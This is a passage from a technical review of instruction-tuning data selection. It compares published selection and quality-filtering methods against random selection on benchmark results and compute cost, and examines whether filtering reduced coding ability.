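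Although the thirds have the same total number of tokens, the loss counts only response tokens, so a third with high response ratios contains much more text that the model learns to produce. In FLAN's top third, the median example had 44 prompt tokens and 24.5 response tokens. In the other two thirds, it had 113.5 prompt tokens and 3 response tokens. Response ratio may therefore predict performance mainly because it reflects the number of tokens that count towards the loss. A fairer test of the examples themselves would give each third the same number of response tokens. The practical advice is the same either way for a developer who pays for every token processed.

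The findings may not apply to chat data. Natural Instructions and FLAN are collections of language tasks, many with answers such as "yes", "positive" or a single letter. Even in the top third of Natural Instructions, the median answer was nine tokens long. A high response ratio there mostly means that an example asks for a sentence instead of a label, and nearly every example in a chat dataset does that. Necula and colleagues also trained on only a tenth of each dataset, to study the early stage of fine-tuning. They used a single random seed, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

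## Large comparisons with random selection

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers typically test selection methods by choosing about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000. But developers of deployed models often train on hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, drawn from even larger pools that mix many sources.

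Results from small pools may not carry over to large ones. Choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 takes the top 5% of a ranking, but choosing them from 5.8 million takes the top 0.2%, and more of those examples may rank that high because of errors in the measure. Scores are also more likely to favour one source when the pool has many. Scoring a larger pool takes more compute, even if the training set stays the same size.

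### Six methods on OpenHermes and WildChat

Xia and colleagues tested six selection methods on two large pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources, covering mathematics, programming and general chat. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, of which the researchers used the 440,000 or so in English. They left out methods such as DEITA that rely on a stronger outside model, which they considered too expensive at this scale. One of the six methods was IFD, and the others work as follows:

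- Cross-entropy selection takes the examples with the highest total loss, which favours long responses.
- SelectIT has a model rate each example from 1 to 5, then combines the probabilities of the ratings across several prompts and, where possible, several sizes of model.
- LESS takes examples whose gradients resemble those of sample examples from a target task.
- DiverseEvol alternates between training a model and adding the examples that lie farthest, in that model's embedding space, from those already selected.
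- ZIP adds examples that make the selected set harder to compress, since repetitive text compresses well.

The researchers selected 10,000 examples with each method and fine-tuned the base versions of Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They also made five random draws. The scores below are averages over BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and the strict and loose versions of IFEval.

| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
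|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mean of five draws | 58.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| Random, lowest to highest | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Full pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

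No method beat the random average in all four columns. The largest lead was 1.5 points, while two random draws from the same pool could differ by 2.4. Losses reached 5.4 points. Xia and colleagues also ran significance tests, and no method came close to a significant advantage. Those tests are weak evidence, because they pool benchmarks whose scores range from about 33% to over 80%, and that spread would hide a gain of a point or two.

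Two of the methods were at a disadvantage. LESS is designed for a known target task, but Xia and colleagues wanted a general model, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target. They also had to simplify DiverseEvol because the original version would have needed more than a terabyte of memory.

HumanEval scores were especially erratic. On OpenHermes, Qwen2 scored 68.5% with IFD selection, the best of any method, compared with 59.3% to 64.3% for the random draws. Llama 3 scored 32.4% with IFD selection on the same pool, the worst of any method, compared with 42.1% to 49.0% for the random draws and 37.6% before fine-tuning. IFD depends on the model, so the two training sets probably differed, but a developer could not have predicted which would help. On WildChat, the five random draws for Llama 3 ranged from 43.9% to 51.9%. A gap of several points on HumanEval between two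 single runs is therefore weak evidence about the data.

Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality when the pool is large. They noticed that DiverseEvol and ZIP, which select for diversity, generally did better than the other four methods. They then reran those four on OpenHermes, this time dividing the pool into clusters and taking the high-scoring examples from each. This raised six of the eight averages, by up to 4.9 points, and lowered the other two.

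However, none of the eight reached the random average even with clustering, so clustering mostly offset losses caused by selecting on the scores. SelectIT is the only one of the four that rates how good an example is, and clustering hardly changed its results (up 0.03 points with Qwen2, down 0.22 with Llama 3). The experiment therefore gives good reason to protect diversity when selecting by loss or difficulty, but it tests little about selecting by response quality.

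Selecting long examples from each cluster worked better, but only with Llama 3, the weaker of the two models before fine-tuning. It beat the random average by 3.2 and 2.2 points with that model, while the differences with Qwen2 were 0.1 and −0.6 points.

### Whether a good method stays good

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) used smaller pools but varied the conditions more. They selected between 1,000 and 10,000 examples from each of four pools: Dolly (15,000 examples), Alpaca (52,000), a subset of FLAN (88,000) and a WizardLM dataset (196,000). They fine-tuned the original LLaMA 7B and compared selection by GPT-3.5 quality ratings, response length, IFD and DEITA with three random draws.

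Only DEITA consistently beat random selection in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, and its lead shrank when the number of selected examples rose from 5,000 to 10,000. On Dolly, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who chose a method from a half-size pilot would have picked the worst one for the full-size run.

The results also depended on the benchmark. Scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval, which are both supposed to measure instruction following, were at best weakly correlated at the smallest budget and almost negatively correlated at the largest. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which of two responses follows an instruction, training on the full pool beat every kind of selection.

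Diddee and Ippolito added an unusual control, a random sample drawn only from examples that none of the methods had chosen. Models trained on this sample did worse than the others in most of the evaluations, so the methods together do find useful examples. An ordinary random sample also includes some of those examples, which may partly explain why no single method reliably beats it.

### Selecting from 5.8 million examples

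The largest comparison is by Ivison and colleagues. They pooled the datasets behind Tülu 2, an openly documented chat model, without the downsampling that its developers had applied. The pool had 5.8 million examples, 94% of them from FLAN and Open Orca. They also drew a smaller pool of 200,000 examples from it.

The researchers used seven benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, HumanEval (counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts passes), AlpacaEval, SQuAD and the multilingual TyDi QA. The last two require a model to answer questions about a passage. In the first experiment, they used each method to choose 10,000 examples for each benchmark and fine-tuned a separate Llama 2 7B model on each selection.

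The method that did best was their own variant of representation-based data similarity, RDS+. It needs a small set of queries, which are solved examples from the target task. There were 8 for GSM8K, 16 for HumanEval and 500 for SQuAD. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run each example in the pool through a language model and record the last layer's hidden state for every token. A hidden state is the list of numbers with which the model represents the text up to that point.
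2. Combine the hidden states h₁ to h_L into one embedding, Σ wᵢhᵢ, where the weight wᵢ is i / (1 + 2 + … + L). For a four-token example, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens count for more because the model has read more of the text by then.
3. Compute embeddings for the queries in the same way.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between every query and every pool example.
5. Go round the queries in turn, each time adding the most similar example not yet picked for that query, until the selection is full.

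The last step, round-robin picking, stops a few queries with many close matches from filling the whole dataset. The weighting in step 2 raised the average on the small pool slightly, from 45.8 when every token had equal weight to 46.4 with RDS+.

These are averages over the seven benchmarks. "Balanced" random selection takes the same number of examples from each source, as far as the sources allow. The two embedding methods also compare pool examples with queries, but they use separately trained embedding models.

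| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed-v2) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Embeddings (GTR-base) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Only RDS+ and one of the embedding methods improved with the larger pool, which should help a good selection method because it contains everything in the smaller pool. IFD lost 2.9 points and selection by high perplexity lost 3.8, as one would expect if the top of a longer ranking contains more mistakes.

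IFD's average also hides a large difference between benchmarks. Compared with random selection on the small pool, IFD raised the AlpacaEval score from 18.4 to 45.9 but lowered the SQuAD score from 83.5 to 57.9. Testing only on AlpacaEval would have missed that drop. Ivison and colleagues found that IFD favoured ShareGPT, a set of conversations with ChatGPT, and a model trained on those learns to write full, chatty answers. SQuAD's scoring compares an answer with a short reference text, and in pilot runs the researchers had seen correct but wordy answers lose marks. The lower SQuAD score may therefore reflect style more than poorer reading.

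The lead of RDS+ also varies across benchmarks. On the full pool, RDS+ beat unbalanced random selection by an average of 9.8 points. More than half of that lead came from AlpacaEval, where RDS+ scored 53.5 against 15.1 for random selection. The researchers used the version of AlpacaEval that does not correct for length. Without that benchmark, the average lead is 5.0 points, mostly from GSM8K (33.9 against 17.4), HumanEval (32.4 against 26.8) and SQuAD (88.5 against 83.6).

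Researchers also give RDS+ samples of the test tasks, which IFD and perplexity don't use. RDS+ selects the data most like those samples, whereas a general quality score ranks examples without information about how people will use the model. The success of RDS+ is useful to developers who can list their target tasks, but it doesn't show that the method can identify good examples in general. RDS+ may partly be matching the form of the answer. Embedding only the responses worked better than embedding only the instructions (45.1 against 43.2), even though the response to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter.

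### One dataset for all seven tasks

Chat models have to handle many tasks, so Ivison and colleagues also used each method to build one dataset for all seven benchmarks. For RDS+, an example's score on a task is its highest similarity to any of that task's queries. Selection cycles through the tasks, taking the highest-scoring remaining example for each. Averaging the task scores instead reduced the result from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarities tend to be higher for GSM8K than for AlpacaEval, so averaging can favor examples useful for mathematics over those useful for chat.

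The researchers selected 326,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool, as many as were in the mixture that Tülu 2's developers had assembled by hand. They then repeated the test with Tülu 3, a newer model, selecting 939,000 examples from a pool of 4.8 million.

| Selection | Tülu 2 pool, Llama 2 7B | Tülu 3 pool, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 74.6 |
| Random, balanced | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| IFD | 35.7 | not run |
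| Embeddings (GTR-base) | 48.0 | not run |
| The developers' own mixture | 49.5 | 73.3 |
| RDS+ with queries from the seven tasks | 50.9 | 76.1 |
| RDS+ with queries from Arena-Hard | 50.4 | 67.3 |

On the Tülu 2 pool, just balancing the sources gained 3.0 points, nearly half of what RDS+ gained. The Tülu 3 pool is less lopsided, and balancing it made no difference to the average. On that pool, the lead of RDS+ over random selection fell to about 1.5 points, but this compares a single RDS+ run with the mean of three random ones, so the comparison needs repeating.

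The Arena-Hard row comes closest to testing RDS+ as a general selector, because its queries are demanding chat requests that don't come from any of the seven benchmarks. On the first pool, using these queries worked almost as well as using the real tasks. On the second, it scored 7 points below random selection. AlpacaEval rose from 75.6 to 84.5, but TyDi QA fell from 71.1 to 49.4 and SQuAD from 89.7 to 66.3. IFD produced much the same trade-off, so the generality of RDS+ appears to be limited by that of its queries.

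### What selection costs

A method that beats random selection on the same number of examples can still lose on the same amount of computing, because the developer could have spent the scoring budget on more training. Ivison and colleagues estimate both costs. For a model with N parameters, training takes about 6N operations per token and scoring about 2N. If the pool has P examples and the developer trains on D of them for two epochs, their formulas make

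cost of RDS+ scoring / cost of training = P / (3D).

The formulas appear to count the scoring pass twice, and counting it once would halve the ratio. With a pool of 5.8 million, scoring takes about 190 times as much compute as training on 10,000 examples, 6 times as much as training on 326,000 and 0.8 times as much as training on 2.5 million. Measured times give a similar ratio for 10,000 examples, since scoring the Tülu 3 pool took 87 hours of H100 time and training took half an hour.

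Selecting a small set from a huge pool is therefore a poor use of computing if the developer needs only one training run. The researchers found that RDS+ became worth the extra computing at about 326,000 examples. A model trained on that selection scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the whole pool, with about 40% of the computing by the same formulas. Models trained on selections of more than a million examples scored higher than the one trained on the whole pool.

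Selecting data with a smaller model also takes less compute. When Ivison and colleagues averaged results over eight fine-tuned models, data selected by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 61.9, compared with 63.0 for Llama 2 7B and 62.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. LESS takes much more compute because it requires computing gradients for the pool three times, and they didn't have enough compute to run it on 5.8 million examples.

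Diddee and Ippolito give costs in dollars for two of their pools that show how much depends on the method:

| Cost in dollars | Alpaca (52,000) | WizardLM (about 200,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating with GPT-3.5 | 13 | 50 |
| Scoring with DEITA | 34 | 130 |
| Scoring with IFD | 111 | 427 |
| Training on the full pool | 16 | 216 |

IFD took more compute than training on the full pool for all four of their pools, and DEITA did for three. The slowest methods are impractical at scale. DiverseEvol took Xia and colleagues five to seven days on eight A100 processors. ZIP needs no graphics processors, but it took about a week to select 50,000 examples. They abandoned a seventh method, Nuggets, because it would have taken over 2,000 hours on 40 processors. A developer who trains many models on one pool can reuse scores that don't depend on the model, which makes the computation easier to justify.

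### Newer methods that report beating random selection

Developers have kept proposing selection methods, often with better results than these comparisons suggest. Four papers from 2026 show the range of evidence.

| Method | Pool | Selected | Reported advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-MSAE | 939,000 | 50,000 | 1.5 to 4.3 points over random |
| Answer divergence | 52,000 to 100,000 | 10,000 | 2.3 to 6.5 points over random |
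| In-context influence | up to 70,000 | 10% | no random baseline on chat data |
| InstructDiff | 10,000 | 1,000 or 2,000 | 4.6 points over the full pool in mathematics |

Of the four, only Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, use a large, mixed pool. This pool is the mixture that Tülu 3's developers had already curated, not the 4.8 million examples it was drawn from. They train a sparse autoencoder to find about 16,000 features in the examples' embeddings and arrange them from broad to narrow. They then repeatedly add the example that best covers features still rare in the selection. They give more weight to examples that DEITA's quality scorer rates higher, and use quotas to control how many examples of each length they select.

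The researchers tested six models, five of which they trained from base versions. Half of the overall score comes from six fixed-answer benchmarks and half from three tests with an LLM judge. H-MSAE beat random selection on all six models, but the details are less impressive:

- The biggest gain, 4.3 points with Qwen3 8B, depends on a suspicious baseline. The random-selection model scored 66.7 on MMLU, while the full dataset and all the other selections gave between 77 and 79. That run probably went wrong.
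- With Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, H-MSAE scored 1.5 and 0.5 points below random selection on the fixed-answer benchmarks. The whole gain came from the LLM judge.
- On HumanEval, it beat random selection with three models and lost with the other three.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing. With Qwen3 4B, the researchers applied the same length quotas to every method and averaged over three seeds. Random selection scored 56.6 (standard deviation 0.7), selection by DEITA's quality score alone 58.1 (0.4), and H-MSAE 58.9 (0.1). The gain of about 1.5 points from DEITA's score is some of the best evidence that a general quality score can beat random selection from a large pool. The quotas applied to the length of whole conversations, so the amount of response text could still have differed between methods.

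Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, ignore the responses in the dataset. They have the model write five answers to each instruction, with settings that make its output more random than usual, and turn each answer into an embedding of length 1. If μ is the average of the five embeddings, the spread of the answers is

D = 1 − |μ|²,

which is 0 when all five are identical. A second quantity, I, is the share of the variation that lies outside its main direction. It is low if the answers differ in only one way, such as length. The score is 0.6D + 0.4I, and the researchers take the highest-scoring instructions from each of 1,000 clusters.

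This study has a stronger design in some respects, because it averaged every result over five seeds and used only benchmarks with fixed answers. The method beat random selection in all six combinations of three pools and two models, and improved the average of two coding benchmarks by 2.2 to 9.9 points. But the pools were small, and each came from a single dataset.

The method is also sensitive to the number of clusters. With Llama 3 8B on an Alpaca dataset, it scored 50.9 using 1,000 clusters, but only 46.2 with 500 and 45.9 with 2,000, while random selection scored 46.1. There is no obvious reason why 1,000 clusters should be so much better, so the choice may be partly overfitted to the benchmarks, although it also did well in the other five combinations. Both models had already been through instruction tuning, and the main results don't include their scores before the extra training, so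 the selected data may have improved the models or just harmed them less than randomly selected data did.

The other two papers provide less evidence about random selection. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* scores an example by placing it in the prompt as a demonstration and measuring how far it lowers the IFD of related examples. Its chat experiments compare this method with the full dataset and four other selection methods. It includes random selection only in a medical test, where random selection usually did much worse than the paper's method. Established methods often lose to random selection, so beating them on chat data doesn't show that the method would beat random selection there.

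*InstructDiff* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a copy of the model on a random tenth of the pool, then measures the original's and the copy's uncertainty about each next token. It discards examples whose loss changed unusually much or unusually little between the two models. From the rest, it keeps those for which the copy's uncertainty fell least, or rose, compared with the original's. The paper reports better results than every baseline, including random selection, but its pools held only 10,000 examples. How well a simple measure works can also depend heavily on the task. Choosing the longest responses gave a chat average of 7.0, close to InstructDiff's 7.5, but a mathematics average of 18.8, far below the 27.1 from training on the whole pool.

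In the H-MSAE and answer-divergence papers, the researchers ran the competing methods themselves, using released code and the same training settings for every method, which is better than copying scores from older papers. But researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method, and Li and colleagues left the competitors at their default settings. Ivison and colleagues were also testing their own method, while Diddee and Ippolito were not.

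### Winners that lose elsewhere

Several methods appear in more than one of these studies, which allows a rough check on them. The table shows how often each had a higher overall average than unbalanced random selection. From left to right, the columns are the experiments by Xia and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues, Cui and colleagues, and Li and colleagues. MIG is a 2025 method that selects data for quality and for coverage of a network of tags.

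| Method | OpenHermes and WildChat | Tülu 2 pool | Tülu 3 mixture | Three smaller pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| ZIP | 3 of 4 | not tested | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| SelectIT | 0 of 4 | not tested | not tested | 0 of 6 |
| Long examples from each cluster | 3 of 4 | not tested | not tested | 4 of 6 |
| MIG | not tested | not tested | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The evaluation explains some of IFD's reversal. On the Tülu 3 mixture, IFD's advantage came mostly from the LLM judge. On the fixed-answer benchmarks, excluding the Qwen3 8B comparison with the suspicious baseline, it never beat random selection by more than half a point, and with Mistral it lost by 4.3 points. But the judge can't explain IFD's wins on the three smaller pools, where every benchmark had fixed answers. Each of those pools came from one source, so IFD had less opportunity to disrupt the mixture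 of tasks.

ZIP's reversal is harder to explain. It was among the best methods on WildChat, but on the Tülu 3 mixture Cui and colleagues found it worse than random selection with all six models, once by 6 points. Similarly, DEITA was the only method that consistently beat random selection in *Chasing Random*, but on the Tülu 3 mixture it did worse than random with three of the six models.

The results for SelectIT and MIG are more consistent. SelectIT, which relies on a model's own ratings, lost to random selection in all ten comparisons. MIG, which combines quality with coverage, won 11 of 12, so its approach looks more promising than ranking by difficulty or by a model's own ratings. But with Llama 3.1, MIG scored 1.9 points below random selection on the fixed-answer benchmarks, so a developer who cares about the skills they test would still need to compare it with several random draws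 from the same pool.

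## What quality filtering did to coding ability

A selection method can raise a model's average score while making it worse at one kind of task. Two papers that filtered chat data for quality reported that coding ability declined. One filtered the Alpaca dataset in 2023, and the other filtered two much larger datasets in 2025. In both papers, the evidence of harm comes from a small number of test questions.

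### AlpaGasus

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ALPAGASUS*, had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of all 52,002 responses in the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5. Some low-rated responses were plainly bad, such as one that answered a request to classify a banana as animal or vegetable with "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." The researchers kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 and fine-tuned LLaMA on them with the same settings they used for the full dataset.

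GPT-4 compared the resulting AlpaGasus models with models trained on all of Alpaca, using 730 prompts from four test sets and seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The AlpaGasus models won on all four sets, at both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training on the filtered data also gave better results than training on a random sample of 9,229 examples. Three people then compared the 13B models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33.

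One of the test sets, from the WizardLM project, sorts its 218 prompts into 29 skills. The 7B AlpaGasus model matched or beat the full-data model on 22 of them. It did worse on the other seven: art, literature, philosophy, common sense, reasoning, code generation and code debugging.

To find out why coding was among them, Chen and colleagues counted the training examples that contained the words "Java", "C++", "C#" or "Python".

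| | Before filtering | After filtering | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 52,002 | 9,229 | 82.25% |
| Coding examples | 718 | 85 | 88.16% |
| Coding share | 1.38% | 0.92% | |

If the filter had removed coding examples at the average rate, 127 would have survived instead of 85. The shortfall of 42 is about four standard deviations, far more than chance would produce, so ChatGPT did rate the coding examples lower than the rest. But most of the loss came from how much data the filter removed overall. Keeping the same number of examples at random would still have removed about 591 coding examples, compared with 633 under the filter.

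The keyword count is rough because it misses requests for a database query or a web page, as well as Python answers that don't name the language. The paper also doesn't establish whether the discarded code was wrong. If it was, ChatGPT rated it correctly, and the problem was that Alpaca had too little good code before filtering.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training data should stay balanced across categories. They didn't test this by putting the missing coding examples back and training again, and some of their own results count against the explanation. The 13B model trained on the same 9,229 examples, with the same 85 coding examples, but it did better than its full-data rival at writing code:

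| AlpaGasus against the full-data model | 7B: wins, ties, losses | 13B: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation (18 prompts) | 3, 5, 10 | 7, 8, 3 |
| Code debugging (10 prompts) | 2, 5, 3 | 1, 7, 2 |

Across the two rows, the 7B model had 5 wins and 13 losses. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about one time in ten, so a few such results are expected among 29 skills. The 13B model had 8 wins and 5 losses. The simplest explanation is that 28 prompts are too few to show an effect in either direction, though a larger model might also need fewer coding examples, and the 13B models trained for five passes over the data instead of three.

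HumanEval, which runs the code instead of asking GPT-4 about it, shows no loss at all. Chen and colleagues also filtered Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 examples written by people, down to 2,996 examples with the same threshold. These are the HumanEval scores for both datasets, in per cent:

| Dataset and model | Random sample | Filtered | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7B | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
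| Alpaca, 13B | 15.24 | 15.86 | 15.74 |
| Dolly, 7B | 9.76 | 9.78 | 7.93 |
| Dolly, 13B | 10.98 | 14.92 | 14.63 |

The filtered data gave the highest score in every row. One problem out of 164 is worth 0.61 points, so the Alpaca differences amount to a single problem or less and don't show that filtering helped. They don't show harm either, even though the random sample would have contained about 127 coding examples and the filtered set had 85. But after training on Alpaca, these models solved only about 20 to 26 of the 164 problems, so their scores had limited room to fall. MMLU, the test of knowledge, was the benchmark where filtering Alpaca did lower performance. The 7B model scored 38.78 with the filtered data and 40.86 with the full dataset.

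AlpaGasus is therefore good evidence that a general quality filter can remove a disproportionate share of coding examples, but it gives little reason to think that removing them made the model worse at coding.

### What is in Tülu 3 and SmolTalk

Alpaca contains so little code that it is a poor test of how filtering affects coding. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets that contain far more code. One is the Tülu 3 fine-tuning mixture, which its developers built to cover a wide range of skills, with a lot of mathematics and code. The other is SmolTalk, which Hugging Face built to make small models good at conversation.

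The researchers annotated nearly every example in both datasets with Magpie, a framework that uses language models to label training data. Llama 3.3 70B assigned each example to one of 12 task categories and rated the quality of the request on a five-step scale from "very poor" to "excellent". This rating measures how clear and specific the request is and does not measure the quality of the response.

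They scored responses differently depending on the number of turns. For a single-turn chat, a reward model scored the response in the dataset and also a response that a reference model had written to the same request. The score is the difference,

Δr = r(dataset response) − r(reference response).

Both responses answer the same request, so any bonus that the reward model gives to a whole topic cancels out. The drawback is that scores now depend on the reference model, so a good answer gets a low score if the reference model is also good at that kind of task.

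Generating reference responses for whole conversations would have taken too much compute, so Llama 3.3 70B rated multi-turn chats directly from 0 to 5. Nearly 90% of the chats received a 5, so the fixed scale hardly distinguished between them, as had also happened when ChatGPT rated single examples.

| | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Examples annotated | 912,000 | 1,025,000 |
| Multi-turn chats | 4.5% | 70% |
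| Mathematics | 36% | 23% |
| Information seeking | 25% | 20% |
| Coding and debugging | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | about 10% | about 30% |
| Coding requests rated "excellent" | 71% | 82% |
| Information-seeking requests rated "excellent" | 34% | 43% |

Labelling each example separately matters for anyone who wants to protect a task from filtering. When Djuhera and colleagues grouped SmolTalk by source dataset, the only source under "coding" was a collection of function calls that makes up 7% of the examples. Coding makes up 13% under the request-level labels, because a good deal of code is in sources counted as general chat.

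### The strict filter and the task-aware filter

Djuhera and colleagues first tried their filters on a representative sample of about 100,000 examples from each dataset. The strict filter kept only examples whose requests were rated "excellent". In addition, the response in a multi-turn chat needed a score of 5, and the response in a single-turn chat needed a reward difference above the median for examples with excellent requests. This left about 80,000 examples from the two samples combined.

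Models trained on this set did worse than the researchers had hoped on coding and, with Llama, on instruction following. They therefore designed a task-aware filter, which relaxes the thresholds only for the tasks that the strict filter has depleted:

1. Apply the strict filter.
2. Find the task categories whose coverage has fallen by more than a set amount.
3. From those categories, add back excellent requests with slightly weaker responses. These are multi-turn chats that scored 4 and single-turn chats between the first quartile and the median.
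4. From the same categories, add good requests with very strong responses. These are multi-turn chats that scored 5 and single-turn chats in the top quarter.

This added only about 3,000 examples, bringing the total to 83,000. The table shows the results of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, with more tests for each.

| Training set | HumanEval | Problems solved | HumanEval+ | IFEval | GSM8K |
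|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 sample, 100,000 | 50.61 | 83 | 30.61 | 66.03 | 65.88 |
| SmolTalk sample, 100,000 | 52.44 | 86 | 34.51 | 65.66 | 67.70 |
| Strict filter, 80,000 | 48.76 | 80 | 32.43 | 64.38 | 66.64 |
| Task-aware filter, 83,000 | 51.22 | 84 | 32.44 | 63.94 | 69.45 |

Djuhera and colleagues describe the strict set as significantly worse on code, but the difference is only three problems compared with Tülu 3 and six compared with SmolTalk. The task-aware filter recovered four problems.

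### How far to trust a few HumanEval problems

HumanEval's 164 problems are a small sample of all the programming tasks a user might ask for. If a model would solve a share p of such tasks, its score on n problems has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With a pass rate of 50% on 164 problems, the standard error is 3.9 points, or about six problems. The largest gap in the table, between SmolTalk and the strict filter, is 3.7 points.

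Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of this error, since an easy problem is easy for both. Even so, a gap of six problems would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the strict model solved no problem that the SmolTalk model missed. That is very unlikely for two separately trained models that each solve about half the problems.

The standard error also leaves out random variation from training. The HumanEval scores from Xia and colleagues' random draws, for example, varied by up to 8 points. Djuhera and colleagues report only one result for each dataset, so we can't tell how much their scores would change if they repeated the training.

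The HumanEval+ results also don't support the claim that the 3,000 extra examples restored some coding ability. HumanEval+ applies more demanding tests to the same problems, and a real gain should have been visible there. The strict set beat the Tülu 3 sample by 1.8 points, but the task-aware set improved on the strict set by only 0.01. The results for the study's second model, SmolLM2 1.7B, are inconclusive because it solved two or three HumanEval problems whatever the training data.

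The comparison also lacks the right baseline. The strict set comes from both datasets, but the researchers compared it with a sample of each dataset alone. A better control would be 80,000 random examples from the two samples combined. Without it, the effect of filtering can't be separated from the effects of combining the datasets and using less data.

The complete datasets allow a fairer comparison. Djuhera and colleagues applied the task-aware filter to them, producing a mixture they call TuluTalk, and also trained a model on the two datasets simply joined together.

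| Training set | Examples | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 939,000 | 58.54 | 45.37 | 50.32 |
| SmolTalk | 1.04 million | 54.51 | 44.27 | 51.38 |
| Both, unfiltered | 1.98 million | 55.88 | 44.88 | 50.74 |
| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 56.49 | 44.33 | 51.62 |

TuluTalk contains about 41% of the examples in the combined pool. The model trained on it solved one more HumanEval problem than the model trained on the unfiltered pool and about one fewer on HumanEval+, so filtering did no measurable harm to coding here. The HumanEval ranking stayed the same after preference tuning, with Tülu 3 at 56.1, TuluTalk at 55.7 and SmolTalk at 54.2.

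This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a smaller dataset, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the task-aware step. The researchers didn't train a model on the full datasets with only the strict filter, and such a model might have done just as well.

Other general-purpose selection methods don't consistently reduce coding ability. Cui and colleagues' method, which partly selects for quality, beat random selection on HumanEval as often as it lost. Quality filtering could still reduce coding ability slightly, but none of these experiments is large enough to establish that.

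### Possible causes

Suppose the losses were real. Several different things could have caused them, and each calls for a different remedy.

Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that filtering left fewer coding examples, and the number in Alpaca did fall sharply. It probably didn't in the 2025 study, where Djuhera and colleagues don't list coding among the depleted categories. Their annotations suggest that coding examples should have survived the strict filter better than those in most other categories.

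By the definition of a median, about half of the single-turn chats with excellent requests pass the filter. About 90% of the multi-turn ones pass, because that share of conversations scored 5. Applying these rates to the published shares of excellent requests gives a rough estimate of 77,000 examples in the filtered set, close to the actual 80,000. Roughly 12,800 of these, or 16 to 17%, would be coding examples. That is a higher share than in either original dataset, and almost as many examples as the roughly 13,000 in the SmolTalk sample.

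The calculation assumes that coding responses score above the median as often as others, which seems reasonable because nearly all of them had a reward difference of zero or more. It gives 15% for information seeking, but the true figure was 12%, so it could be off by a few points. The error would have to be much larger for coding to have been depleted as it was in Alpaca.

The strict set's smaller size could explain part of the drop, but probably not all six problems. The set was a fifth smaller than each of the samples it was compared with. In the same study, training on all of Tülu 3 instead of 100,000 examples raised HumanEval by 7.9 points, and the same step with SmolTalk raised it by 2.1. If the score rises by a constant amount each time the data doubles, cutting 100,000 examples to 80,000 should lower the score by between 0.2 and 0.8 points, or roughly one problem.

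Training on more Alpaca data made almost no difference to coding ability. The 7B model scored 11.59 on HumanEval with 9,229 random examples and 11.69 with all 52,002. LLaMA may not have learned much from additional mediocre coding examples.

Djuhera and colleagues suggest that strict filtering hurt coding by removing tasks that teach a model to follow instructions. Many of these tasks are requests for information, advice, creative writing or reasoning, which people often word loosely, so a filter that keeps only excellent requests removes a lot of them. Information seeking made up 12% of the strict set, compared with 25% of Tülu 3 and 20% of SmolTalk. A model that follows instructions less well might then misread a programming task.

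Restoring some of these examples coincided with a higher HumanEval score, but Llama's score on IFEval, which measures instruction following directly, fell slightly from 64.38 to 63.94. SmolLM2's IFEval score rose from 49.19 to 52.50, but HumanEval was too hard for that model to show any benefit. Neither model showed both better instruction following and clearly better coding, so the evidence for this mechanism is weak.

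A language model that grades code without running it can miss a bug or reject a correct but unusual solution. If it often makes these mistakes, a quality filter based on its grades will keep some broken code and throw out some good code, even if the number of coding examples stays the same. Neither of the two filtering studies checked for this. The best evidence comes from research on code-only datasets.

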